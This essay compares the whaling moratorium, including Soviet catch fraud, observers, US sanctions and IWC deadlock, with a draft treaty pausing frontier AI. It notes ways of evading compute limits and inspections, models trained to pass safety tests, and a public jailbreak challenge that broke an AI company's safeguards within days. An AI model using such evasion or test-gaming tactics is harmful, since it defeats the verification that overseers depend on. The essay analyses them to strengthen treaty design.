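How much this exemption lets through depends on when the treaty starts. More models become exempt with each month of negotiation, and the newest are usually the most capable. The draft sets the cut-off at the day the agreement enters into force, so a developer that anticipated the date would have a strong incentive to finish its largest training run first. Whalers could also continue after the 1982 vote, but only until the zero limits began, whereas a model finished the day before a pause would remain in use throughout it.

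Further training is limited to 10^23 FLOP, but the text appears to apply this limit to each run, not to the model's total. A developer could plan eleven successive runs of 9.5×10^22 FLOP, which would add more than 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and a hundred runs just under that size would add nearly 10^24 FLOP. The treaty should count all the training a model has received since the cut-off, including training under a new name.

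Exempting old models would also require proof of which models are old. CITES, the treaty on wildlife trade, exempted ivory acquired before its rules applied, and smugglers passed off ivory from newly killed elephants as antique. Developers could likewise present a new model as one they had kept private. The parties could prevent most of this by requiring every developer to register a digital fingerprint of each of its private models, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if the weights do. They should collect the fingerprints on the day negotiations are announced and exempt only the models on that list, so that nobody gains by rushing to finish another.

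## Detecting violations and punishing them

From 1948 onward, Soviet whalers killed about 179,000 more whales than their government reported to the IWC. No objection, reservation or permit covered these catches. The whalers took protected species, undersized whales and nursing mothers, and the IWC had no way to check the figures it received.

### Each government polices its own whalers

Article IX of the Whaling Convention requires each government to take "appropriate measures" to apply the rules to its own ships and people. The same government prosecutes offenders and reports infractions to the Commission. As Alexander notes, the Commission has no enforcement arm, so it can't fine whalers or send police to sea. The original Schedule required two inspectors on every factory ship, but the government responsible for the ship appointed and paid them.

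Governments report small offences under this system. For 2011, the United States reported that its hunters had killed a bowhead calf, and South Korea reported the killing of 21 minke whales. But when a government orders the violation, Article IX leaves that government to investigate and prosecute its own officials.

Article IX also bars crews from earning bonuses on illegally killed whales. Soviet crews earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary for meeting production targets, and illegal catches counted towards those targets.

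### What the Soviet fleets killed

In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham drew on formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists who had sailed with the fleets. They estimate that the Soviet Union killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, a third, to the IWC. The table gives some of the largest discrepancies.

| Species and region | Reported | Killed |
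|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Minke, Antarctic | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei, Antarctic | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue, Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The last row, by contrast, shows over-reporting. Soviet officials reported about 8,000 more Antarctic fin whales than their fleets had killed, perhaps to make the number of legal whales match the amount of oil and meat. The overall figure of 178,726 subtracts this excess. The gap for only the species that officials under-reported is about 190,000 whales.

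South Pacific humpbacks suffered most. Two Soviet fleets killed some 25,000 of them in Antarctic waters in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand, which hunted the same whales legally, ran out of whales and closed. In the eastern North Pacific, Soviet whalers probably killed most of the remaining right whales, which had been off limits to all commercial whalers for decades. A recent estimate puts that population at about 30 animals.

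False figures also led the Commission to make worse rules. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed many undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. Other members concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so the Commission cut the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards the smaller females, which whalers had already severely depleted.

### Why it went on for so long

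Soviet planners set each fleet a production target without considering how many whales were left, and often based it on the fleet's catch from the year before. A crew that did well one year therefore had to kill more the next. In 1966 the inspectors on one North Pacific fleet recorded that it had caught 4,391 of its 6,006 whales (73 per cent) against the rules, and the fleet still missed its target.

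In 1968 the inspectors on the same fleet banned the hunting of undersized sperm whales, and the catch fell sharply. Moscow then told them to work with the captains and make sure the fleet met its plan. According to *Soviet illegal whaling* (2011), the national inspectors mostly helped fleets reach their targets and routinely ignored illegal catches.

Other governments saw only the official numbers, but there were clues that these were false. Around 1960 the Soviet Union agreed to take no more than a fifth of the Antarctic catch, and then doubled its fleets there from two to four, even though two could easily have taken that share. Other governments may have assumed that the Soviet Union, with its planned economy, was willing to run ships at a loss. In the 1961/62 season it reported 18.5 per cent of the Antarctic catch but actually took 28 per cent. Ivashchenko and Clapham think that many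 people at the IWC knew the Soviets were cheating, but probably not on what scale.

Japan had its own reasons not to press for better checks. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compares Japan's reports on Antarctic sperm whales with the true records of a Soviet fleet that hunted in the same period. Before 1972 the Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, and only 153 were long enough to be legal. Japan reported killing 5,799 females, 5,686 of them legal. Its whalers would have had to find 37 times as many large females as the Soviets did. Most of the reported lengths also fell within 40 centimetres above the legal minimum, which is very hard to explain unless somebody made them up.

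### Eighteen years to get observers aboard

Independent observers could have exposed most of this. Norway proposed them in 1954, but the Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, kept finding reasons to wait:

- Procedure kept the proposal off the IWC's agenda until 1957.
- Norway and the Netherlands left the treaty for a time around 1960, and the Soviet Union declined to discuss observers while any Antarctic whaling country was outside.
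- Once they were back, it wanted to wait until all five Antarctic whaling countries had ratified a deal on national quotas. It also said it would accept observers only from communist countries.
- Members agreed on draft rules in 1963. The Soviet Union then demanded a new division of the quotas first, while Japan refused to discuss quotas until the observer rules were settled.

Observers finally joined the fleets in 1972. According to a secret Soviet report from 1961, 60 per cent of the Soviet Antarctic catch broke the rules, and all of this illegal catch would end if foreign inspectors came aboard.

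The large-scale cheating stopped in 1972, but by then the whalers had killed so many humpbacks and right whales that few were left. Smaller violations continued. Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year of the scheme, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. *What's the catch?*, a study of Japanese sperm whale records, points out that a single observer couldn't be on deck 24 hours a day, and that some observers colluded with the crew.

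### How the truth came out

No one admitted the fraud in public until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 1993 Alexei Yablokov, a biologist who advised President Yeltsin on the environment, told a conference of 1,500 marine mammal scientists what the fleets had done. The introduction to Berzin's *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by a scientist who had sailed with the fleets, calls the speech a national confession. Several Soviet scientists had kept the real catch data at considerable personal risk, while officials who had run the scheme destroyed other records.

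Russian scientists soon published corrected figures for the Antarctic. Corrections for the North Pacific took much longer, because the records lay in state archives in Vladivostok until Ivashchenko found them. Her husband, Clapham, wrote in the Vashon Beachcomber, a local American newspaper, that the work had made her unpopular with the Russian government. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, used these records to revise the totals more than sixty years after the first false returns.

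Hundreds of people in each fleet must have known that the reports were false. They had no safe way to tell anyone abroad, and the treaty offered them no protection if they tried.

### DNA from the meat counter

Since the 1990s, geneticists have checked on whaling without boarding ships by buying whale meat in shops and restaurants and identifying the species from its DNA. With a more detailed DNA profile, they can also tell whether two pieces of meat came from the same whale.

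*Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales*, published in 2010, used this method on meat from restaurants in Los Angeles and Seoul. The researchers identified fin, sei and Antarctic minke whales, which Japan was hunting under research permits but which nobody could legally trade between Japan, South Korea and the United States. Meat from a fin whale on sale in Seoul in 2009 matched meat bought in Japan two years earlier. It had been exported illegally, although the whale had probably been killed lawfully.

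Researchers can also estimate how many whales reach a market by buying meat there repeatedly. The less often a new sample matches a whale they have already found, the more whales must be supplying the shops. The geneticist Scott Baker and his colleagues used this method in South Korea, where shops could sell only whales that had drowned by accident in fishing nets. They estimated in 2007 that meat from about 827 minke whales had passed through the markets in five years, while fishermen had reported 458.

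When a species can be hunted legally, testing meat bought in shops can't show whether a particular whale was caught legally. Researchers also need a register with the DNA of every whale that whalers were allowed to kill, so that they can identify meat from any other whale. Norway and Japan both set up such registers. But by 2010 outsiders had tested Norway's only once and Japan's not at all, so buyers and other governments still had to trust the whaling states' own records.

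### Fishing rights as a penalty

Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody can punish it. The United States partly filled this gap with two domestic laws. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the Secretary of Commerce can certify to the president that another country's nationals "diminish the effectiveness" of a conservation treaty. The president may then ban imports from that country. The law at first allowed bans only on fish, but later extended to any product. By 1978 the Secretary had certified five countries over whaling. No president banned imports in response, but each country promised to do better.

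Congress passed the Packwood–Magnuson Amendment in 1979 to make penalties less discretionary. Once the Secretary certified that a country was undermining the Whaling Convention, the government had to cut that country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half. Neither law required the whaling to be illegal, so a country could lose fishing rights even for whaling under a valid objection.

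Japan was in that position after 1982. Its fleets caught fish off Alaska worth far more than its whaling. In November 1984 the two governments made a deal. Japan would keep to agreed catches, withdraw its objection to the moratorium and end commercial whaling by 1988. In return, the Secretary wouldn't certify Japan.

The American Cetacean Society and other conservation groups sued, arguing that the law obliged the Secretary to certify any country that exceeded an IWC limit. Two lower courts agreed. In *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), the Supreme Court reversed, five to four. The majority held that the Secretary had to certify a country whose whaling diminished the treaty's effectiveness, but could decide whether a particular catch did so. The dissenting justices thought that any catch above the limit plainly diminished it, and that the Secretary had bargained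 away a penalty Congress had made mandatory.

The bargain probably saved more whales than the penalty would have. If Japan had lost half its fishing allocation at once, it would have had less reason to give up its objection. Its withdrawal of the objection took effect in stages from May 1987. But the ruling also confirmed that a nominally automatic penalty isn't automatic if an official can choose whether to trigger it.

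The threat also worked on the Soviet Union and Norway. The United States certified the Soviet Union in 1985 for exceeding its minke quota and halved the Soviet fishing allocation. The Soviets stopped whaling two years later, though their fleet was also ageing and expensive to run. The United States certified Norway in 1986, and Norway then announced that it would suspend its commercial hunt.

### Why the threat faded

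US law gave American fishermen first claim to the fish in US waters, so foreign allocations shrank as the American fleets grew. When the United States certified Japan in 1988 over its new research whaling, President Reagan barred it from fishing in those waters, but it had almost no allocation left. Japan had given up its objection to the moratorium to keep fishing rights that disappeared within a couple of years. Foreign fleets no longer have any such rights, so the Packwood–Magnuson penalty is now useless.

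That left import bans under the Pelly Amendment, which presidents have been unwilling to use. When Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, the United States certified it again, and President Clinton had officials draw up a list of possible sanctions but imposed none. Alexander counts three certifications of Japan over research whaling and two of Iceland, in 2004 and 2011. He describes the law's history as a series of certifications without sanctions.

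After the 2011 certification, President Obama told officials to raise whaling with Iceland and to review cooperation with it. Iceland killed no fin whales the following season. The tsunami in Japan, Iceland's main export market for whale meat, is a more likely reason than the diplomacy, and Icelandic whalers killed 134 fin whales in 2013.

An import ban would also have hurt American importers and might have broken trade rules. Norway and Iceland were NATO allies whose whaling was arguably lawful. The United States also needed votes at the IWC for its own Alaskan hunters, which made a trade war over whales awkward. The fishing penalty had been much easier to use because it cost Americans nothing and even gave them more fish. If recent reports of American tariff threats against Iceland are accurate, trade pressure may be coming back, this time from a government less worried about trade rules.

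Hurd is right that the moratorium "can be neither abandoned nor enforced" by its members. For a few years, however, the United States enforced it from outside the International Whaling Commission, because it controlled access to fishing waters that the whaling states valued more than whaling.

### What the MIRI draft would monitor

The MIRI draft gives foreign inspectors a much larger role than the Whaling Convention does. It also relies on several independent sources of information, so that a false report from one source should conflict with information from another.

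| Subject | How the draft would check it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Registers with locations and serial numbers, site visits, sales and power records | Small clusters are hard to find |
| New chips | Monitoring from the factory to the data centre | The few countries that make chips must take part |
| Training runs | Review of code and data in advance, inspectors on site, copies of the model | Covers only declared sites |
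| Daily use of chips | Inspectors, sealed cameras, power and network measurements, reruns of declared work | The best tools need years of development |
| Research | Interviews, auditors inside companies, whistleblowers | Research leaves few physical traces |

A chip register lets inspectors compare the chips that factories have made with those that governments have declared or destroyed, and ask about any difference. Scher and colleagues would require fourteen days' notice and approval before anyone moved chips, and would count broken chips as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed. The IWC had no comparable register, although the Soviet Union had four fleets for a quota that needed two, which is the kind of mismatch a register can reveal.

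Enforcing a pause requires knowing what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Other countries knew about the Soviet factory ships but couldn't see what came aboard, and outsiders can't see what a data centre is computing either. Article VII of the draft therefore puts inspectors and instruments inside data centres. If they can't establish that the chips are doing only permitted work, the owner has to switch the chips off. Whaling had the opposite default, and fleets kept hunting for eighteen years while members argued about observers. The rule has a serious weakness, though, because the United States and China can apparently veto orders to switch off their own data centres.

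To monitor research, the draft would let American and Chinese officials interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get secure reporting channels, protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families, and contracts couldn't bar them from speaking. These clauses would have helped the Soviet scientists who hid the true catch data for decades.

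The technical body must also pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments, which would each run their own verification effort. This is probably the best protection against another Soviet-style fraud, because each government would have the means and a strong motive to check the other's figures.

### What inspectors could and couldn't verify

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can locate data centres with 100,000 H100 chips, and probably those with around 10,000, from their size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to find the smaller sites through sales records, mandatory reporting and ordinary police work.

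Restrictions on research are harder to verify. In his June 2026 paper, Scher sorts 28 possible methods by how promising they are and how soon governments could use them. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and traditional intelligence work are ready now. So are signed statements from several employees that their company is doing no forbidden research, though a determined cheat could arrange false ones. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence the best ways to discover secret projects. He cites an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

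For organisations that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated checks. Software could read a company's code and alert a human only if it found signs of forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also check each large training run for new methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research, even if it was hidden. Most of this needs more development, especially the tools for checking what chips are doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for secure monitoring devices built into chips, and until then inspectors would have to be physically present.

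Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s, even though clusters that small can produce important innovations. He therefore expects a ban to work partly by discouraging people. Most researchers and companies obey the law, and he guesses that a credible ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. Even a cut to 10 per cent would be very large, but those who carried on would include whichever governments were most determined to continue.

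Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and automation makes them harder to detect. Until now, a hidden project has needed both chips and expert researchers, any of whom might talk. Once AI systems can do the research, a project will mainly need chips. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so negotiators shouldn't count on whistleblowers and interviews remaining as useful as they are now. Inspectors would have to rely more on tracking chips.

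Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be. The evidence seems good for large, declared sites and fairly weak for small or hidden ones. Scher also warns that governments might misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, and a state with a record of doing so would now have an international treaty to justify it.

### Inspections that need the suspect's consent

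A treaty most needs surprise inspections for hidden sites. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, any party can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country must give access within 24 hours of approval. But the Executive Council must approve the request by consensus. If American intelligence discovered an undeclared data centre in China, China could block the inspection. The United States could also block inspections of its own sites, and either country could block an inspection of an ally's.

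The veto matters most for undeclared sites, because inspectors would already be present at declared ones.

The draft also lets the inspected country reject individual inspectors, a common rule in arms control. The technical body would keep lists of people approved in advance. But the Soviet Union's demand for observers from communist countries shows how a government could use this right to stall, so the lists should be complete before the treaty takes effect.

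Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a much stronger rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes to stop it within twelve hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and the accused state has no right to refuse the inspection. No government has requested such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. A government that accuses another and finds nothing is embarrassed, and it may expose its intelligence sources or invite an accusation in return. A strong right to inspect can deter cheating without being used, but it is hard to know whether this one does.

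The AI treaty could copy the chemical weapons rule. But the Council has only two members, so excluding the accused would leave its rival to decide alone. The United States could then inspect Chinese sites whenever it liked, up to the draft's existing cap of twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country. Both powers would face the same cap, and each might accept intrusive inspections in exchange for the right to conduct its own. If they wouldn't accept this, a panel of experts from other countries could block clearly frivolous requests.

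Inspections may also come too late. A party that first asks for an explanation may wait five days for an answer, then for the Council to consider its request, and then up to 24 hours for access. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach the Strict Threshold in less than half that time. Inspectors might still find the chips and records afterwards, but the model would already exist. A country under suspicion should therefore have to switch off the site while the Council considers the request.

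### Who would punish the United States or China?

Article IX of the MIRI draft, like Article IX of the Whaling Convention, leaves each government to punish its own researchers and companies. That should work when a company breaks the rules against its government's wishes. When the government itself commits the violation, Article XI lets the Executive Council demand extra monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the Council must first determine that there was a violation, and neither the United States nor China could be found in violation unless it agreed to that finding.

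As a last resort, Article XII allows any party to sabotage or attack facilities to stop the development of superintelligence. The main objection is that one government could start a war, possibly between nuclear powers, on evidence the Council would review only afterwards.

Against most countries, the threat of losing access to chips would be more useful. It resembles the American threat to withdraw fishing rights, since a small group of suppliers controls something that nearly everyone wants. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a country that lost its suppliers would fall steadily behind. But losing access to chips would take effect more slowly than a fishing ban, because the country could keep using the chips it had.

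This leverage could also fade. The United States lost its leverage over Japan when it stopped letting foreigners fish in US waters, and chip suppliers would lose theirs if other countries learned to make advanced chips. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring the Council's consensus before anyone transfers chipmaking equipment, even to another party.

Neither of the two leading powers is very exposed to a supply cutoff. The United States already restricts what China can buy, which leaves less to withhold. American companies depend on suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but all three rely on the United States for security and would be very reluctant to cut it off.

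Penalties for smaller states could at least be harder to bargain away than the American ones were. The treaty could require chip deliveries to stop as soon as the technical body found a serious violation, and to resume only when both Council members agreed that the country had complied. An official who wanted to spare a friendly government would then need the other power's consent. But it would also be harder to offer leniency in exchange for a larger concession, as the United States did with Japan in 1984.

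Washington and Beijing could each threaten to resume training frontier AI if the other cheated. That strong threat, the only one they would have against each other, might well deter open cheating, since each would lose the protection it joined for. But it is a poor response to a small or doubtful violation, because carrying it out would end the pause.

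## Review dates, deadlock and withdrawal

When the Commission set commercial catch limits at zero in 1982, it also promised to review the ban's effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits". But it only had to consider changes. The zero limits had no end date, so they would stay until three-quarters of the voting members agreed on other numbers, which has never happened.

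### A formula for safe catches

One reason for the moratorium was that scientists couldn't calculate safe catches with the methods they had in the early 1980s, as Hammond and Donovan explain. The Scientific Committee spent eight years developing a better method, the RMP, and was still working on it when the 1990 deadline passed. In 1991 it chose a calculation by the scientist Justin Cooke as the core of the RMP, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*.

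The old formula in the Schedule depended on a stock's maximum sustainable yield, which nobody could measure well. Cooke's calculation needs only past catches and counts of living whales, with their margins of error. In outline, it works like this:

1. The program tries out many possible histories of a stock. Each starts from a different original population and growth rate, and the program subtracts the recorded catches year by year.
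2. It gives more weight to the histories that end up close to the actual counts.
3. It works out a catch for each history. If the stock is at or below 54 per cent of its original size, the catch is zero. Above that, the catch is 3 × *μ* × (*D* − 0.54) × *P*, where *P* is the present number of whales, *D* is that number as a share of the original stock, and *μ* measures how fast the stock can grow.
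4. It ranks all these catches by size and picks one somewhat below the middle.

Suppose one history has a stock of 20,000 whales, 74 per cent of its original size, and a *μ* of 0.02. Step 3 then gives a catch of 240. If 20,000 whales were only 60 per cent of the original stock, the catch would be 72. When the counts are poor, histories in which the stock is badly depleted remain plausible, and these lower the catch limit. If a government stops counting whales, the procedure starts to phase out its catch limit after eight years without a survey.

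The Committee tested the procedure on simulated whale populations, including cases with wrong catch records and biased counts. The Commission then chose how cautious the procedure should be, with a setting that would leave a slow-growing stock at 72 per cent of its original size after a century of whaling. Norway and Japan, which now apply the formula on their own, use 60 per cent. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, gives that figure for Japan. The Committee had also tested this looser setting, so it isn't reckless, but it allows larger catches and no other government had a say in it.

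### Accepted in 1994 and never used

The Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the RMP, but in 1993 the Commission declined to adopt it, and Philip Hammond resigned as the Committee's chair in protest. A year later, members accepted the RMP in the IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994). The resolution barred its use until they had agreed on a system of inspection and observers, more detailed rules for surveys, and a way to keep total catches within the limits, and had written all of this into the Schedule.

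Members had good reason to insist on inspectors, since they had just learned how many whales Soviet fleets had killed in secret. But the list of demands grew. In 1998 the International Whaling Commission agreed that catch limits should also take account of whales that die in fishing nets or collisions with ships. Members later discussed DNA registers, killing methods and the cost of observers. They also disagreed about whether the moratorium would end once the scheme was complete, and by 2006 the talks were at an impasse.

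Better drafting might not have prevented the deadlock, because some governments opposed commercial whaling no matter how many whales there were. Others had voted for the moratorium as a temporary measure until scientists could set safe catch limits. Paragraph 10(e) suited both groups because it left open what would count as safe enough. Their disagreement became clear only after the scientists had finished their work.

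In 2010 the Commission considered a different deal, which would have set reduced catch limits for all whaling for ten years, including hunts under objections, reservations and research permits, while leaving the moratorium in place. The hardest questions were the catch limits and international trade in whale products, according to the IWC (2010). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Japan said the main obstacle was the demand that it end its Antarctic hunt. When the talks collapsed, anti-whaling groups called it a success because the ban would stay, according to the Taipei Times (2010). Whaling states could also accept the result because they kept their opt-outs.

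### Recruits, aid and votes

If all 89 current members of the IWC vote, a change to the Schedule needs 67 votes, and 23 members can block it. In practice the blocking number is often smaller, because some members don't attend or lose their vote over unpaid fees. Only 57 had voting rights near the end of the 2024 meeting, so 15 could have blocked a change.

The rule stops whaling states and their allies from lifting the moratorium, and it also stops their opponents from creating the South Atlantic whale sanctuary they have wanted since the 1990s. The sanctuary proposal failed by one vote in 2024, according to Presseportal's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium* (2024), which carries a statement by the Swiss marine conservation group OceanCare.

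Both sides have tried to shift the balance of votes by bringing in new members. *"Normalizing" the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Bowman, 2008) recounts how many countries with no whaling industry joined in the 1970s to protect whales, and how their votes made the moratorium possible. From the late 1990s, a number of Caribbean, African and Pacific states joined or moved to Japan's side. Among landlocked members, Mongolia and Mali usually supported Japan, while the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Luxembourg opposed it.

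In 2006 Japan's side won a vote by 33 to 32, with one abstention, on a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal force. Lifting the ban would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast, so Japan's side was 16 short even at its strongest. A year later, new members had given the other side the majority again.

Japan's critics say it bought this support with aid. In 2001 Masayuki Komatsu, a senior official at its Fisheries Agency, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that Japan lacked military power and had to rely on diplomacy and promises of development aid. His government denied trading aid for votes. A year earlier Atherton Martin, Dominica's environment minister, had resigned over his country's vote against a whale sanctuary, which he blamed on Japanese pressure. Strand and Tuman, in *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization* (2012),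 found a statistical link between Japanese aid and votes for Japan's positions.

This is fairly strong evidence that aid mattered, but the correlation doesn't establish how many votes it changed. Japan gives much of its fisheries aid to small states that depend on the sea, and some of them would probably have shared its views on using marine animals anyway. Recruitment also gains either side much less than it seems to, because a group with a secure quarter of the votes can already block any change, and further recruits help only with resolutions and procedure.

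### Japan leaves

In September 2018 Japan proposed a package of reforms at the Commission's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil. A new committee would have prepared catch limits for abundant stocks, and members would have worked towards allowing a simple majority to change the Schedule. Delegates debated the package together with a Brazilian declaration in support of the moratorium, according to IISD. They rejected Japan's package by 41 votes to 27, with 2 abstentions.

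With only 27 votes, Japan would have lost even under the simple majority rule it was asking for. Its opponents could have used the new rule to create their sanctuary. Japan may have hoped to win over more members later, or it may have wanted a clear refusal to justify leaving. It announced its withdrawal on 26 December.

Under Article XI of the Whaling Convention, a member that gives notice by 1 January leaves on 30 June of the same year. Japan gave notice just before that deadline and waited only six months, whereas a government that gave notice on 2 January would have to wait almost eighteen. A member needs no reason to leave and owes nothing when it does. After hearing of a notice, every other member has one month to give its own and leave on the same day, though none did so after Japan's. The objection procedure similarly gives governments extra time to follow a rival.

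Japan resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019, but only in its own waters, and ended its Antarctic hunt. Once it had left the treaty, it could no longer use research permits. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also obliges states to work through international organisations to conserve whales, so a commercial hunt on the high seas would have been much easier to challenge. The Antarctic fleet had also depended on subsidies for years.

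The table shows the present hunt. It combines population estimates from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs with figures from the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*. Before it sets the allowable catch, the agency deducts whales that die in fishing nets.

| Species | Estimated population | Yearly limit under the formula | Allowed in 2026 | Killed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
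| Minke | 20,961 | 167 | 145 | 88 |
| Bryde's | 16,518 | 154 | 153 | 143 |
| Fin | 19,299 | 60 | 58 | 60 |
| Sei | 15,455 | 56 | 56 | 35 |
| Total | | 437 | 412 | 326 |

Japan's 2025 catch was about half the 637 whales it killed under research permits in 2018. It was higher than the 2023 catch, which ThePrint reported as 294, partly because Japan added fin whales to its hunt in 2024. Japan's new factory ship, the *Kangei Maru*, took 70 whales on one voyage in 2026, according to KBC's *世界唯一の捕鯨母船「関鯨丸」博多港初入港* (2026).

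Japanese scientists still study whales in the Antarctic, but they no longer kill them. In the 2025/26 season they attached satellite tags to 10 Antarctic minke whales and took skin samples from 12, according to the Government of Japan's *Japan’s Scientific Progress Report on Large Cetaceans in the fiscal year 2025*. Japan had earlier called such methods impractical for minke whales. These numbers are too small to disprove that claim, but Japan evidently considered some Antarctic research worth doing even when it produced no meat.

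Withdrawal therefore ended Japan's whaling in the Antarctic, which the court ruling of 2014 had failed to do. But it also meant that other governments lost their say over Japan's catches. Japan itself sets the limits and asked outside experts to review some of them. It could raise the limits at any time without breaching the treaty it has left.

### The Hobart meeting of 2026

The voting blocs remained after Japan left. In 2024 Antigua and Barbuda, which has no whaling industry, withdrew a proposal aimed at ending the moratorium and said it would try again in 2026 (The Tico Times, *Global Whaling Ban Stays in Place After IWC Meeting*, 2024). It tried again at the IWC's 70th meeting, held in Hobart, Australia, in late September and early October 2026.

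The new draft resolution, co-sponsored by Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo, called for talks on the "sustainable use" of whales and opened a path towards commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Grenada, which wasn't a sponsor, withdrew the text on the last day. OceanCare's *IWC70* attributes the withdrawal to massive opposition from other members, and adds that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block the IWC's budget.

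Even if the resolution had passed, whaling would have stayed illegal, because lifting the ban requires a change to the Schedule. The sanctuary proposal, which also required such a change, failed again at the same meeting. Antigua and Barbuda and St Lucia had both voted for the moratorium in 1982, so a majority that adopts a ban can't count on keeping its members. But changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes, so just over a quarter is enough to keep the ban.

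### How a pause on AI would end

The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, with a review every three years. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last decades. They name conditions that might end it, including an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under international monitoring.

A review every three years has the same weakness as the single review promised for 1990. If the reviewers can't agree, the rule stays as it is. The whaling ban continued at full strength under those conditions, but a fixed limit on computation for AI would weaken during a deadlock as algorithms improved.

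Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys the rules for ending nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties. None of these treaties defines what would count as enough success to end the whole agreement. Their rules mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Finke proposes a five-year pause. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to work out conditions for raising the limit on computation step by step. The parties would have to agree to these conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties hadn't agreed after five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it.

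Under this plan, the pause apparently ends if the parties can agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. A government that wants to resume training then only has to refuse every proposal for five years. The whaling moratorium has the opposite default, since it stays in force until the IWC agrees to change it, and opponents of whaling can keep it by refusing. Negotiators would probably fight harder over the default than over the conditions themselves, because the default decides who gains from a deadlock.

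If the pause has a known end date, companies that expect it to lapse can also buy chips, build data centres and plan their first large run, so that work restarts at full speed. Finke sees this danger and suggests the treaty may have to restrict these preparations too. His five years would also be long enough for a limit on computation to lose most of its effect if nothing else restrained research. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match one of about 2.4×10^26 FLOP today, roughly ten times the size of GPT-4's training run.

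### Vague conditions and precise ones

Suppose six years into a pause, most American researchers are convinced that a new alignment method works, and most Chinese researchers aren't. The MIRI draft would end the pause when there is a consensus. The United States could cite a large majority of published papers as evidence of one. China could answer that a consensus must include its own scientists, or that the method hasn't been tested on a model capable enough to defeat it. The pause would forbid building such a model. The dispute could last for years even if both governments acted in good faith.

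As in the IWC, some supporters of a pause would want it to be permanent. Finke mentions proposals to rule out certain levels of AI ability for good. Other supporters mainly fear for jobs or the balance of military power. They could all sign a treaty under which development would resume "when it is safe", and then find that a solution to one group's problem doesn't satisfy the rest.

Precise conditions avoid some of these disputes but are easier to game. Finke notes that companies would work hard to meet the wording of a condition, whether or not doing so served its purpose, and that opponents of resuming might work just as hard to prevent it from being met. The table shows how both problems could affect conditions he discusses.

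| Condition | How it could cause deadlock | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree that alignment methods work | Members dispute who is an expert and how many must agree | Governments appoint experts who share their view |
| A capable model resists a fixed set of attacks | Members dispute whether the attacks are hard enough | Developers train the model for the test |
| No serious AI incidents for several years | Members dispute which harms AI caused | One side stages an incident, or the other hides one |
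| A joint international AI project is running | A state whose membership is required stays out | A state joins but keeps its best researchers at home |

Anthropic's work on protecting a model from misuse shows how a precise test can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make the model answer ten forbidden questions, and none got harmful answers to all ten. In a later public challenge, several people broke through the whole test within five days. If the first result had been the condition for lifting a pause, the condition would have been met before the challenge showed that the safeguards could be broken.

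A treaty could use both kinds of condition. A model would first have to pass tests that an independent body keeps secret until the developer hands the model over, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. A panel named in the treaty would then judge whether passing is enough to justify raising the limit, and would have to publish its answer within a set time. A Council member that refused to raise the limit should have to say which condition was unmet. It could keep its veto but couldn't quietly add new demands, which is what happened with the whaling scheme.

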